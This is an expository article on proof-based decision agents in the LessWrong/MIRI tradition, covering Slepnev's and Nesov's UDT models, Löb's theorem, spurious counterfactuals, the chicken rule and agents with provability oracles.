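# Provability oracles in formal agents and the consistency of counterfactual worlds

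## Background: agents that reason about their own source code

A proof-based agent is a computer program that chooses an action by searching for mathematical proofs about what follows from each one. Decision theorists associated with the web forum LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, have studied such agents since about 2010, mostly to work out what it means for a deterministic program to have options. Such a program returns only one action, and Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, ask what "would happen" if it selected a different one. Taken literally, the question is about the consequences of a logical impossibility, from which classical logic lets one derive anything.

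A provability oracle, a hypothetical device that correctly determines whether a given formal theory proves any given sentence, offers a way around this. If an agent has this oracle and defies any proof about its own action, the theory cannot settle what the agent will do, and any one of its possible actions can be assumed without contradiction. The argument rests on a few theorems of logic, mostly from the 1930s to the 1950s, and on a particular way of writing down a decision problem.

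### Decision problems as programs

Textbook decision theory assumes a function f that gives the value of each action, and the task is to find the action a that maximizes f(a). Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare this to playing a video game, where the player sits outside the game and controls it by pressing buttons. An agent inside its environment has no such function. It has only the environment, which includes its own choice.

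The programmer Vladimir Slepnev turned this situation into a pair of programs in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). In the notation he later adopted, a universe program U() takes no input and returns a number, the utility. While running, it calls an agent program A(), which also takes no input and returns a number that stands for an action. Both programs are deterministic, and A() has access to the source code of both. The designer has to write A() so that U() returns as high a value as possible across many different universes, without knowing in advance which one A() will be in.

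His example is Newcomb's problem. A predictor sets out two boxes. The first always holds 1,000. The second holds 1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take the second box alone, and otherwise it is empty. The agent can take only the second box (action 1, "one-boxing") or both (action 2, "two-boxing"). As a program, with a predictor that simply runs the agent's code, the problem looks like this:

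```
U():
    prediction = A()
    if prediction = 1:  second = 1,000,000
    else:               second = 0
    if A() = 1:  return second
    else:        return second + 1,000
```

If A() returns 1, U() returns 1,000,000. If A() returns 2, U() returns 1,000.

*Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) argues that an agent should not treat the calls to A() in U() as the variable it controls. Replacing each call with the source code of A() shows that U() is a constant program, whose code alone determines its output. In Nesov's example, a predictor runs a different program, A2(), which always returns the same action as A() but whose code need not resemble it. An agent that varies only the visible call to A() and holds A2() fixed will find that taking both boxes pays 1,000 more whether the second box is full or empty. So it takes both boxes (action 2), A2() returns 2 as well, and the agent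 ends up with 1,000. To do better, it has to work out from the code how the universe depends on its choice, including where the code does not call A() by name.

The same thing happens in a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs, which Soares and Fallenstein use as their example. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose an agent assigns the other player a fixed probability p of cooperating. Cooperation is then worth 2p and defection 2p + 1, so the agent defects whatever p is. But the other player runs the same code, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have cooperated and gotten 2 each.

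### Programs and sentences that refer to themselves

A() needs its own source code, but it cannot store a full listing of itself, because it would then have to be longer than itself. It can instead generate the listing by quining, a technique named after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The program stores a template with a blank in it and an instruction to fill the blank with a quotation of the template. Carrying out that instruction produces the text of the whole program, which the program can then analyse like any other text. Kleene's second recursion theorem guarantees that this always works. Demski and Garrabrant use the same technique to let A() and U() refer to each other.

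Sentences of arithmetic can also refer to themselves. Kurt Gödel assigned a number to every formula, so that statements about formulas become statements about numbers; ⌜φ⌝ denotes the number of φ. By the diagonal lemma, for any formula ψ(x) there is a sentence θ such that the theory proves θ ↔ ψ(⌜θ⌝). In effect, θ states that it has the property ψ. The construction is a quine in arithmetic. Let d(x) be the number of the sentence obtained by substituting x into the formula numbered x. Let β(x) be the formula ψ(d(x)), and let θ be β(⌜β⌝). Then θ is the sentence ψ(d(⌜β⌝)), and d(⌜β⌝) is the number of θ, as the lemma requires.

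Runs of programs have code numbers too, so "A()=1" is shorthand for an ordinary arithmetic statement that some number codes a complete run of A() ending in the output 1. This lets a theory about numbers prove things about an agent.

### What a theory can prove about itself

A formal theory consists of axioms that a computer can recognise and everything that follows from them by the rules of first-order logic. The best-known rule is modus ponens, which derives ψ from φ and φ → ψ. "First-order" means that "for all" and "there is" range over the objects of the theory, here numbers, and not over sets of them. Peano arithmetic (PA) has axioms for zero, the successor operation, addition and multiplication, and an induction axiom for each formula. S stands for the theory used for the agent's proofs, usually PA.

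PA can formalize any finite computation step by step, so if A() is an ordinary program that halts and returns 1, PA proves A()=1 and therefore A()≠2. This makes it difficult to ask what the program would have gained by acting differently, because adding the assumption A()=2 produces a contradiction.

S is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true of the natural numbers. A sound theory is always consistent, but a consistent theory can prove falsehoods, as an example below shows. The two properties are easy to confuse. The first version of the central proof in Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) claimed that a certain event would make S inconsistent, but a reader pointed out that the argument showed only that S would be unsound.

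Since proofs also have code numbers, S can express the statement "some number codes a proof of φ in S". Logicians write it □φ. With ⊥ for a fixed contradiction such as 0≠0, the sentence □⊥ says that S is inconsistent. The lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* list three conditions that □ satisfies in PA:

1. If S proves φ, then S proves □φ.
2. S proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
3. S proves □φ → □□φ.

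S does not generally prove □φ → φ, the statement that φ is true if it is provable. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, says that if S proves □P → P, then S already proves P. The proof resembles a joke argument for the existence of Santa Claus, which Open Logic Project's *Löb's Theorem* sets out. Take the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose it is true. Then what it claims holds, so Santa Claus exists. This reasoning establishes the sentence itself, so the sentence is true and Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable", and the fallacious step becomes legitimate because the theorem assumes that S proves □P → P.

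Suppose, then, that S proves □P → P. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence L for which S proves L ↔ (□L → P). The following are all theorems of S:

1. □L → □(□L → P), from the definition of L by conditions 1 and 2.
2. □L → (□□L → □P), from line 1 by condition 2.
3. □L → □□L, by condition 3.
4. □L → □P, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □L → P, from line 4 and the assumption □P → P.
6. L, because line 5 is just what L is equivalent to.
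7. □L, from line 6 by condition 1.
8. P, from lines 5 and 7.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) is a special case of Löb's later theorem. The statement that S is consistent, ¬□⊥, is the same as □⊥ → ⊥. If S proved it, then by Löb's theorem S would also prove ⊥. So a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

Löb's theorem appears throughout the literature on these agents. Patrick LaVictoire's introduction to the theorem, written for MIRI and excerpted in MIRI's *New report* (2015), explains that this is because the theorem isolates the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. A proof-based agent does this constantly, since its action depends on what S proves about that action.

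### Models in which arithmetic is inconsistent

A model of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms are true. The ordinary natural numbers are a model of PA, but there are others. Gödel's completeness theorem, from 1929, says that a theory proves a sentence exactly when the sentence is true in every model of the theory. Equivalently, every consistent theory has a model. Since any proof uses only finitely many axioms, a theory has a model whenever every finite set of its axioms does. This is the compactness theorem, which LibreTexts' *Compactness* derives in this way.

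The lecture slides *Applications of Compactness* use a short argument to show that arithmetic has nonstandard models. The argument adds a new name c to arithmetic, with the axioms 1 < c, 1+1 < c, 1+1+1 < c and so on. Any finite set of these axioms is true of the ordinary numbers if c is large enough, so by compactness the whole collection has a model. In that model, c is greater than every ordinary number. The model begins with a copy of 0, 1, 2, … and has further elements beyond them.

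If PA is consistent, it remains consistent when □⊥ is added as an axiom, with □ still meaning provability in PA. Otherwise PA would prove ¬□⊥, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. The extended theory therefore has a model, in which some element satisfies the formula "x codes a proof of ⊥". This element must be nonstandard, because PA proves of each ordinary number that it codes no such proof, and the theorems of PA are true in all its models. The "proof" it codes can't be written out in finitely many steps. Every sentence □φ is true in this model, since a contradiction implies everything. PA plus □⊥ is thus consistent but not sound, because its extra axiom is false of the natural numbers.

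### "If I did a" as an implication

A() must compare its actions, so it needs a way to express "if I did a, the result would be u" that a theorem-prover can handle. Slepnev chose the implication A()=a → U()=u. In Newcomb's problem, S proves two useful implications from the source code of U() alone. If A()=1, then both calls return 1, the second box is full, and U()=1,000,000. If A()=2, the same reasoning gives U()=1,000. With Nesov's disguised predictor, the agent first needs a proof that A2() and A() return the same action. It can then use the same argument without being told where its copies are.

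An easier method is to replace the agent with other programs and see what each one earns. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, grants that this gives correct values in simple universes. He keeps the implication because he wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction, and reasoning from what A() itself returns is closer to that.

The drawback is that → is the material implication of classical logic, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. When the first part is false, the implication is true regardless of the second part. If the agent takes one box, then "A()=2 → U()=1,000" is true, but so are "A()=2 → U()=0" and "A()=2 → U()=1,000,000,000".

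Truth alone therefore cannot guide action. A reader of Slepnev's 2010 post gave an example. Suppose U() returns 1,000 if A() returns 1 and 5 otherwise, and an adviser tells the agent that action 1 implies a utility of 1 and action 2 implies a utility of 5. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both pieces of advice are now true, the first because the agent never took action 1. Slepnev replied that the difference between truth and provability seemed to be the central issue in decision theory.

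Provability filters out the bad implications, but only for actions that S does not refute. If S proved both A()=2 → U()=1,000 and A()=2 → U()=2,000, it would also prove A()≠2. So, as Nesov observes, the provable consequences of an action that S does not refute agree with one another. If S does refute an action, every consequence of it becomes provable. Benson-Tilsen calls an implication that holds for this reason a spurious counterfactual. Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which three actions, High, Med and Low, lead to outcomes 3, 2 and 1, and a proof-searching procedure has to name the best action for a program that always returns Low. PA proves that this program does not return Med, and hence that Med implies outcome 3. If the procedure examines Med before High, it names Med.

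The standard test case is the five-and-ten problem. An agent may take a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill and cares only about the money, so U() returns 5 if A()=5 and 10 if A()=10. It should take the 10. But if it takes the 5, then "A()=10 → U()=0" is true, and an agent that believed this implication would seem to have a good reason to take the 5. Because of Löb's theorem, some proof-searching agents can prove this implication and take the 5 as a result. Demski and Garrabrant point out that replacing proofs with probabilities does not remove the problem. An agent certain that it will not take the 10 gives that action probability zero, so its expected value conditional on taking the 10 is 0/0.

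### Oracles

A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that correctly determines whether any given program eventually stops; Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no ordinary program can do this. A provability oracle correctly determines whether S proves any given sentence φ. A halting oracle can serve as a provability oracle, since one can write a program that searches all the proofs in S and stops if it finds one of φ, then use the oracle to determine whether that program stops. Slepnev's 2011 agent uses its halting oracle only in this way. Nobody can build either device, but Soares and Fallenstein defend the assumption by saying that their procedure is meant to define the best action, not to be a practical algorithm.

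When the oracle's correct answer is yes, S proves φ and, by the first condition on □, also proves □φ. When the correct answer is no, S never proves ¬□φ. S can prove that if any sentence is unprovable in S, then S is consistent, because a contradiction implies every sentence. A proof of ¬□φ would therefore give S a proof of its own consistency. An ordinary halting program returns the same action in every model of PA, but a program that acts on a no from the oracle may not, because the answer to every question is yes in a model where □⊥ is true.

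## Agents without an oracle, 2010 to 2012

The earliest proof-based agents were ordinary programs that could in principle run on any computer. The one in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* looks through all proofs in S up to a fixed maximum length N. It keeps the theorems of the form A()=a → U()=u, finds the one with the highest u, and returns its action:

```
A():
    best = nothing
    for each proof in S of length at most N:
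        if it proves "A()=a → U()=u" for some a and u:
            if u is higher than the value in best:  best = (a, u)
    return the action in best
```

Slepnev suggested that the program could return a random action or zero if the search finds nothing. Either way it halts. One reader worried that in a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies, each copy would have to run the other forever. This doesn't happen, because the agent only checks proofs about U() and itself, without running either, and there are finitely many proofs of length at most N.

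In Newcomb's problem, the agent takes one box if N is large enough to include the short proof of A()=1 → U()=1,000,000, whatever else the search finds. Let a be the action that the agent returns and u the value attached to it. Since the search found a theorem with the value 1,000,000, u is at least 1,000,000. If S is sound, the theorem A()=a → U()=u is true, and its premise holds because the agent returned a. U() therefore returns at least 1,000,000, and only one-boxing achieves that. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012) applies the same argument to an agent that spends a set number of steps searching for lower bounds of the form A()=a → U()≥u, where u is rational. Using rational bounds avoids comparing arbitrary real numbers, which no algorithm can do in general.

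The argument establishes the outcome only for the action the agent takes. A reader of Slepnev's post noted that the argument does not show, in any similar sense, that U() would have returned 1,000 if the agent had taken both boxes. For this agent, that claim has no clear meaning beyond the fact that the search found the theorem A()=2 → U()=1,000.

### Options that contradict the axioms

In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov argued that an agent can control the output of U() even though the code of U() already fixes it. The agent usually can't work out the output before it acts, but it can make statements about its own action true. If it returns 1, it makes A()=1 true, and the theorem A()=1 → U()=1,000,000 then implies that U() returns 1,000,000. Nesov called this "ambient control" because the agent's influence is not tied to any particular place in the code of U(). He called the pair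 of theorems that leads the agent to act, one for each action, a "moral argument". Only the theorem for the action the agent doesn't take is vacuous.

The action the agent doesn't take is still logically impossible. If the agent takes one box, S proves A()≠2, as it does for any halting program that returns 1. The counterfactual theory S + A()=2, which should describe what happens if the agent takes both boxes, is therefore inconsistent and has no model. Soares and Fallenstein call such counterfactuals "counterpossibles".

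Nesov observed that the agent normally acts before it finds any such refutation, so the consequences it has found look like a coherent description of a possible world.

If S is sound, it has no proof within the length limit of which action Slepnev's agent takes, except possibly one so close to the limit that a few more lines would exceed it. Suppose that S had a proof of A()=1 well below the limit. A few more lines would prove A()≠2, and from there A()=2 → U()=1,000,000,000, still within the limit. The agent would then rank action 2 highest and take both boxes, so S would have proved a falsehood. S does have a proof that follows the agent's run step by step, but it is far longer than the limit, because the run includes checking every proof up to length N.

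The agent can't use this argument to predict that it will take one box. It would have to show that no later proof assigns two-boxing a higher value, which requires assuming that its own proof system is consistent. This became a problem when Slepnev's readers turned to games. Two identical agents in a symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma can cooperate, because S easily proves that they act alike. One reader sketched an argument that they would also cooperate if their payoffs differed slightly. Suppose there is a short proof that each cooperates exactly when the other does. Then each can prove that cooperating leads to the better outcome, so both cooperate, and Löb's theorem removes the initial assumption. Slepnev replied that the middle step fails and that, as far as he could see, a slight asymmetry in the payoffs "breaks everything". S can prove that the agent finds those two theorems, but not that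 it acts on them, because S can't exclude a further proof that defecting yields 42.

### A chicken rule with two limits

Slepnev's agent keeps its own action unprovable only as a by-product of taking the highest value it finds. Nesov proposed an explicit instruction for this, the chicken rule. In a comment on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, he recalled formulating it in April 2011 as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, relates the rule to the halting problem. If some program could predict whether any given program halts, another program could look up the prediction about itself and do the opposite, so no such predictor exists. An agent can likewise do the opposite of what its own proof system predicts.

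Without an oracle, the agent can apply the rule only to proofs up to some length, and it needs a second, shorter limit for the theorems it acts on:

```
A():
    for each action a:
        if S has a proof of A()≠a of length at most L2:  return a
    for each action a:
        find a proof of A()=a → U()=u, of length at most L1, for some u
    return the action with the highest u
```

The shorter limit, L1, must be long enough to include the natural proofs, which derive each action's value from how U() works. In Newcomb's problem these proofs don't depend on how A() works, so the designer can write them out and measure their length in advance.

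L2 has to be somewhat more than twice L1. Suppose S had proofs within L1 of two different values for one-boxing, A()=1 → U()=1,000,000 and A()=1 → U()=0. Combining them proves A()≠1 in a length of at most 2·L1 + c, where c is the length of the few closing lines. If L2 is at least 2·L1 + c, the agent finds this proof in its first loop and returns 1, unless it has already returned another action for the same reason. Either way, it takes an action that S has proved it does not take, so S is unsound. A sound S therefore proves at most one utility for each action within L1. The natural proofs are within L1, so the agent can find only the values they give, and it takes one box.

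The same reasoning shows that the first loop never returns anything if S is sound. The agent therefore never acts on the chicken rule, but without the rule in its code there would be no guarantee.

The contradiction still exists, but only at much greater proof lengths. Suppose L1 is 1,000 symbols, c is 200, L2 is 2,200, and proofs use an alphabet of 50 symbols. An agent that checks every string of up to 2,200 symbols checks more than 10^3,700 strings before it acts. A proof of A()≠2 that retraces this run step by step is therefore more than 10^3,700 symbols long. The agent checks only proofs of up to 2,200 symbols, and a sound S has no proof of A()≠2 that short.

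Nesov considered this guarantee as good as an oracle's, except that the designer has to know L1. A reader pointed out that the method could be circular. L2 is part of the agent's code, so raising it changes the agent and could lengthen the proofs about the agent that L1 is supposed to cover. Nesov agreed that this was possible. It does not happen in his version of Newcomb's problem, but in general the designer needs a value of L1 that is still large enough after L2 is set.

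Nesov also tried the trick on facts other than the agent's own action. In a variant of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor", the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. It can simulate the predictor, learn the prediction, and take both boxes whatever the prediction is, so the predictor has to leave the second box empty. Nesov suggested a predictor that fills the box only if it proves that the agent one-boxes. The agent, in turn, takes both boxes if it proves within M steps that the predictor will fill the box. If S is sound, no such proof exists within M steps, and the agent may then be simple enough for the predictor to predict. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), which these agents formalize, objected that the agent would be bound to find a proof that simply simulates the predictor. Nesov replied that M is very small compared with what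 the agent could do, and that the agent would decide before it reached such a proof. He left open the problem of proving that the agent one-boxes and that the predictor foresees it. Wei Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to make unpredictable. Nesov tentatively suggested all of them, if their dependence on the agent's action remained provable.

### Searching without a limit

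Slepnev disliked having a limit. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* he called it a "magic constant", because the designer can't determine the right value from the universe program alone. If it is too small, the agent misses the natural proofs. In a comment on *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, he wrote that the agents with time limits came first, and that he and his colleagues turned to oracles mostly to get rid of the limit.

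The agent could instead search without a fixed limit and stop once it has a theorem for every action, but then the order of the proofs matters. Nesov imagines a contrived proof system that lists A()=1 → U()=0 and A()=2 → U()=1,000 before anything else. An agent that stops there takes both boxes. Its choice makes A()=1 false, which makes the first theorem true, so the proof system has proved nothing false. An agent that searched exhaustively up to a large enough limit would find the same theorem, but it would also find A()=1 → U()=1,000,000 and act on the higher value.

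It would help if the agent could recognise spurious theorems and ignore them, but nobody had a definition. Slepnev considered this a bigger problem than the limit. His readers made several suggestions, all of which had already come up on the mailing list where he and Nesov discussed decision theory:

- An implication is spurious if the shortest way to prove it is to refute its first half or prove its second half. Slepnev answered that he could defeat this test by tweaking the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.
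- An implication is trustworthy if its proof does not look at the agent's code. This is too strict, since an agent may have to examine its own code to recognise a disguised copy of itself in U().
- The agent could have a tiny chance of acting at random, so that S can't rule out any action. According to Slepnev, this works only if all copies of the agent make the same random choice, which is unrealistic in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Writing that correlation into the problem would also tell the agent where its copies are, when finding them is part of the task.

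### How an agent can prove that it takes the 5

A spurious theorem doesn't have to come from a contrived list. Benson-Tilsen derives one in the five-and-ten problem with Löb's theorem. Suppose the agent looks for one theorem per action, uses the first it finds, and has no chicken rule. Each of the following lines is supposed to be a theorem of S:

1. A()=5 → U()=5, from the code of U().
2. □(A()=5 → U()=5), from line 1.
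3. (∗) The agent finds the proof of A()=5 → U()=5.
4. □(A()=5) → □(A()≠10), because the agent returns only one action.
5. □(A()=5) → □(A()=10 → U()=0), because an implication with a false premise is true.
6. (∗) □(A()=5) → the agent finds the proof of A()=10 → U()=0.
7. □(A()=5) → A()=5, from lines 3 and 6, because 5 is more than 0.
8. A()=5, from line 7 by Löb's theorem.

If S is sound, the agent takes the 5. The derivation doesn't assume this. Line 7 is only the conditional that if S proves the agent takes the 5, then the agent takes it, and Löb's theorem turns this conditional into a proof that it does.

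The two lines marked (∗) infer from the existence of a proof that the agent finds it, which requires S to prove facts about the agent's search order. Line 6 is more demanding. A proof of A()=10 → U()=10 certainly exists, so S must prove that the agent would find a proof of A()=10 → U()=0 first, if one exists. S can't always prove this. If it could, the same argument with the two actions exchanged would prove A()=10, and S would be inconsistent. Whether the agent fails therefore depends on its search order, and Benson-Tilsen's main theorem, from 2014, gives the action for each order in a simple class of agents.

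The derivation breaks down for both of the agents with fixed limits. An agent that collects every theorem up to a sufficient length also finds A()=10 → U()=10 and prefers it to the 5, so line 7 does not follow. An agent with the chicken rule takes the 10 if it finds the proof of A()≠10 that line 4 provides, and again line 7 does not follow. (For agents that read only proofs of limited length, the argument would also need a version of Löb's theorem for such proofs.)

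### A limit that depends on the proofs found

In March 2012 Slepnev found a way to do without the oracle or the preset limit. The agent in *A model of UDT without proof limits* first searches for theorems of the form A()=a → U()=u until it has one for each action. It then takes the length L of what it has found and applies the chicken rule to proofs up to a much greater length f(L), for example 10^L. If it finds no proof of A()≠a, it returns the action with the highest value.

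Slepnev's test case is a universe that returns 5 if A()=1 and 10 otherwise. Suppose the agent first finds a spurious proof of A()=2 → U()=0. The proof must contain the statement it proves, so L is probably greater than the length of the code of U(). A limit of 10^L is then easily enough to include the natural proof of A()=2 → U()=10. The two proofs together refute A()=2, so the agent finds the refutation and returns 2, which is impossible if S is sound. The agent therefore never finds the spurious proof, and it returns 2 because of the natural proofs.

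One reader asked why f should grow so fast and whether L+1 would be enough. Slepnev thought L+1 would work in practice, and that the fast growth was mostly for reassurance and to make proofs about the agent easier. Nesov gave a better reason for it. With L+1, two theorems that give the same action different utilities could have proofs of almost the same length, so it would make little sense to call the one with the shorter proof more natural. With 10^L, the chicken rule ensures that any rival theorem has a much longer proof than the theorem the agent uses.

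Slepnev's correctness proof depends on how the code of U() is written, and it may fail for another program that returns the same value. He did not mind this, since two programs can return the same number and still pose different decision problems. The agent also fails if a spurious proof is exponentially shorter than the natural one. Slepnev suspected that someone could construct such a case, but he had not found one.

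### A valid proof that leads the agent to the 5

Benja Fallenstein had been the first to warn that spurious proofs could be a problem for UDT, and Nesov and another forum member had asked for a formal example. Five days after the post on proof limits, Slepnev supplied one, writing as cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. His agent receives a proof from outside, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid:

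```
U():
    if A(Q()) = 1:  return 5
    else:           return 10

A(P):
    if P is a valid proof that, for some a and u,
       A(Q())=a → U()=u  and  A(Q())≠a → U()≤u:
        return a
    else:  choose in some other way
```

Q is a program that supplies the proof. Slepnev first tried giving the agent a fixed proof P, but P would have had to contain statements about A(P), and therefore a full copy of itself. A program can avoid this problem by quining.

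Let X be the sentence "if A(Q())=1 then U()=5, and if A(Q())≠1 then U()≤5". Q goes through all proofs in S until it finds one of X, and returns it. The rest is an application of Löb's theorem:

1. Suppose S proves X. Then Q finds a proof of X and passes it to the agent.
2. The proof is valid and names action 1 as the best, so the agent returns 1 and U() returns 5.
3. This makes X true. Its first half holds because U()=5, and its second half holds because A(Q())≠1 is false.
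4. S can carry out steps 1 to 3, so S proves □X → X.
5. By Löb's theorem, S proves X.

So Q finds a proof of X, and the agent returns 1 and gets 5, although action 2 would have given it 10. Every proof is valid and every theorem is true. Slepnev concluded that an agent needs more than a source of mathematical arguments that is always right, because valid arguments can lead the agent to any action.

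In Nesov's view, Q is dangerous because it accepts only one conclusion. An ordinary proof search takes whatever proof it finds first, while Q skips the natural proofs and continues until it finds a proof of X. The chicken rule, which makes an agent first look for refutations of its own actions and take any action it refutes, would give some protection. X and the natural theorem A(Q())≠1 → U()=10 together imply A(Q())≠2, so an agent following the rule would take action 2 if it found this refutation. A proof of X could mislead the agent only if the combined refutation were too long for its search.

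Slepnev was more worried that an agent could end up with a bad proof searcher by accident. Suppose the branch of U() that returns 10 first runs a long computation. The natural proof that action 2 is best has to follow the whole computation and becomes much longer, while the spurious proof for action 1 can ignore that branch and stays about the same length. A proof searcher that starts with the actions likely to have the shortest proofs, which seems a harmless way to save time, may then find the spurious proof first. This is close to the weakness he had identified in the agent that searches up to 10^L. If the long branch returns 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof leads the agent to the correct action, so a correct choice doesn't show that the agent's reasoning was sound.

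The agent in this example gets its proof from a program designed to mislead it. One reader asked whether a universe could also be written to fool an agent that goes through all proofs in order of length and acts on the first one that names a best action. Slepnev did not know. Another reader proposed several universes that search for proofs about the agent and penalize it for acting on the wrong proof. Slepnev found gaps in the arguments for the early versions. The last version searches for proofs in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. Slepnev also questioned one step of the proof that this version works, and the two did not settle the question.

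## The agent with a provability oracle, December 2011 to early 2012

In late 2011 Slepnev posted a thought experiment about an agent with a halting oracle. Nesov pointed out that his chicken rule would give a much nicer result there than it had for ordinary programs. Slepnev published the combination a few days later in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* and credited the basic idea to Nesov and himself.

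With an oracle, the chicken rule needs no length limit. The agent asks whether S proves A()≠a at all, by a proof of any length, and takes a if the answer is yes. The whole algorithm has three steps:

```
A():
    for each action a:
        if S proves A()≠a:  return a
    for each action a:
        find a u such that S proves A()=a → U()=u
        if there is none:  give up
    return the action with the highest u
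```

In the middle step, the agent can ask the oracle whether a search for such a theorem would ever end, and run the search only if the answer is yes, so it never searches forever.

### Why the agent takes one box

Slepnev's test case was again Newcomb's problem, where one-boxing (action 1) pays 1,000,000 and two-boxing (action 2) pays 1,000. His proof consists of two lemmas.

**Lemma 1.** S proves A()=1 → U()=1,000,000 and A()=2 → U()=1,000.

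As before, both implications follow from the code of U() alone.

**Lemma 2.** If S is sound, it proves no other utility for either action.

The argument is the same as for the agent with two length limits, except that there are no lengths to compare. If S also proved A()=1 → U()=42, it would prove A()≠1, and the chicken rule would make the agent take an action that S proves it does not take, so S would be unsound. The same argument rules out any value other than 1,000 for action 2.

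It also shows that a sound S refutes neither action, so the first step returns nothing. The next step finds utilities of 1,000,000 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2, regardless of the order in which it checks the proofs. The agent therefore returns 1, and U() returns 1,000,000.

One reader asked why this needed a proof, since a program that always returns 1 does just as well. Slepnev answered that the same A() works for many different universes.

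S can't prove A()=1 by retracing the agent's run, the way it could for an ordinary program. Before the agent returns 1, the oracle has to answer no twice, once for A()≠1 and once for A()≠2, and S can't prove either answer correct without proving its own consistency.

### Soundness and consistency

Lemma 2 assumes that S is sound. In the comments, Slepnev and his readers worked out how much would follow if S were only consistent, assuming that S fully describes how the oracle works. Let a be the action the agent checks first in the chicken step, and b the other.

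If S is consistent, it can't prove A()≠a. If it did, it would also prove that it proves A()≠a. Together with the agent's code, this would let S prove A()=a, making S inconsistent.

A reader found that this argument does not extend to b, though Slepnev first thought it would. Suppose S proves A()≠b. The agent then returns b unless it has already returned a. To rule that out, S would have to prove that A()≠a is unprovable, which again implies that S is consistent. The contradiction therefore appears only in S + Con(S), which is S with the added axiom that S is consistent. The agent is certain to avoid playing chicken on b only if S + Con(S) is consistent too.

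PA + □⊥, which is consistent but not sound, shows what can go wrong. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem uses it as S and checks action 1 first:

1. S proves that PA is inconsistent, and hence that S, which contains PA, is inconsistent as well.
2. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so S proves that S proves A()≠1.
3. From the agent's code, S concludes that the agent returns 1. So S proves A()=1 and therefore A()≠2.
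4. S is in fact consistent, so it does not prove A()≠1. The oracle correctly answers no for action 1 and yes for action 2.
5. The agent returns 2 and gets 1,000.

The contents of the boxes play no part in this. With this S, the agent takes action 2 in every universe.

Even a sound S can't prove Lemma 2, since the lemma says that certain sentences are unprovable in S. So the proof that the agent using S one-boxes can't be carried out in S itself, though it can be in a stronger theory. One commenter suggested that if S is PA, the proof is probably valid in something like ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC proves that PA is sound, because it proves that the set of natural numbers exists and that every axiom of PA is true of it. An agent could use ZFC as S, but the proof would then need the further assumption that ZFC is sound.

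Another reader objected that the proof undermined itself. It shows that A()=1 and hence that A()≠2, but the reader argued that the agent takes action 2 if a theory proves A()≠2, so any theory containing the proof would be unsound. This objection confuses the theory used to analyse the agent with the theory the agent asks about. ZFC can prove A()≠2 without triggering action 2 if the agent asks only what PA proves.

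### Questions about programs that call the oracle

A() calls the oracle to ask about sentences that describe A() itself. One reader objected that no halting oracle could answer such questions. He first proposed an agent that takes b if S proves that it takes a, and takes a otherwise. S can't correctly settle what this agent does, so he concluded that S didn't deserve to be called an oracle. Slepnev agreed that some questions remain open, but replied that every oracle in theoretical computer science has this limitation for programs that call it, and that his agent needs answers to only some questions.

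The reader then argued that the difficulty lay in the definition. The halting problem is a set L of pairs, each a program and an input on which it halts. The oracle determines whether a given pair belongs to L. L must be defined before an oracle for it can exist, so L can't contain programs that call that oracle.

Slepnev answered that the agent uses the oracle only to determine whether a search for a proof in S halts, never whether A() or U() halts. The search checks strings of symbols against the rules of S and makes no oracle calls, so whether it halts is an ordinary halting question, even when the sentence to be proved is about a program that calls the oracle. The reader accepted this.

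S still needs some assumptions about the oracle to prove much about A(). Slepnev believed that his proof works even if S assumes only that the oracle gives identical answers to identical questions. In Newcomb's problem, U() calls A() once for the prediction and once for the choice, and Lemma 1 requires both calls to return the same action. If the oracle could change its answers between calls, the prediction could be 1 and the choice 2. Lemma 2 requires the oracle to be correct, but S does not have to assume that it is. Slepnev thought that S could also include a full definition of the oracle without causing problems.

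### Optimality relative to a theory

Slepnev's main reason for the construction was that it defines the best action. The agent returns whatever action S proves to be optimal, if there is one. It needs neither a preset limit on proof length nor a way to recognise spurious theorems, because a sound S proves at most one utility for each action. The universe is still deterministic and still contains the agent, but S can't prove what the agent will do, so, as Nesov noted, S remains consistent with each of the agent's possible actions.

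The way U() is written also matters less. Slepnev pointed out that if S can prove that some other program is equivalent to U(), the agent can use that equivalence and still win. His March 2012 agent, which has no oracle, lacks this guarantee.

One reader proposed dropping the chicken rule and having the agent pick the best action among those that S does not refute. Another commenter called this fatalist, because if S proved that the agent takes a particular action, it would refute all the others, and the agent would take that action without comparing it with anything. The agent would be predicting its action from the laws of nature when it should be deciding what to do. The chicken rule keeps every action in the comparison.

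Slepnev's definition does not cover a universe in which some action has no provable utility. His instruction for that case was to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair". Such a universe is easy to write. Suppose that action 2 yields utility 0, and that action 1 yields 5 if S is consistent and 10 if it is not. Suppose also that S is sound and contains a full description of the oracle, and that the agent checks action 1 first.

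- S can't prove that action 1 pays 5. In a model of S where □⊥ is true, the oracle answers yes to everything, so the agent returns 1 and gets 10.
- S can't prove that action 1 pays 10 either. If it did, the agent would take action 1 and get 5, and S would have proved a falsehood.

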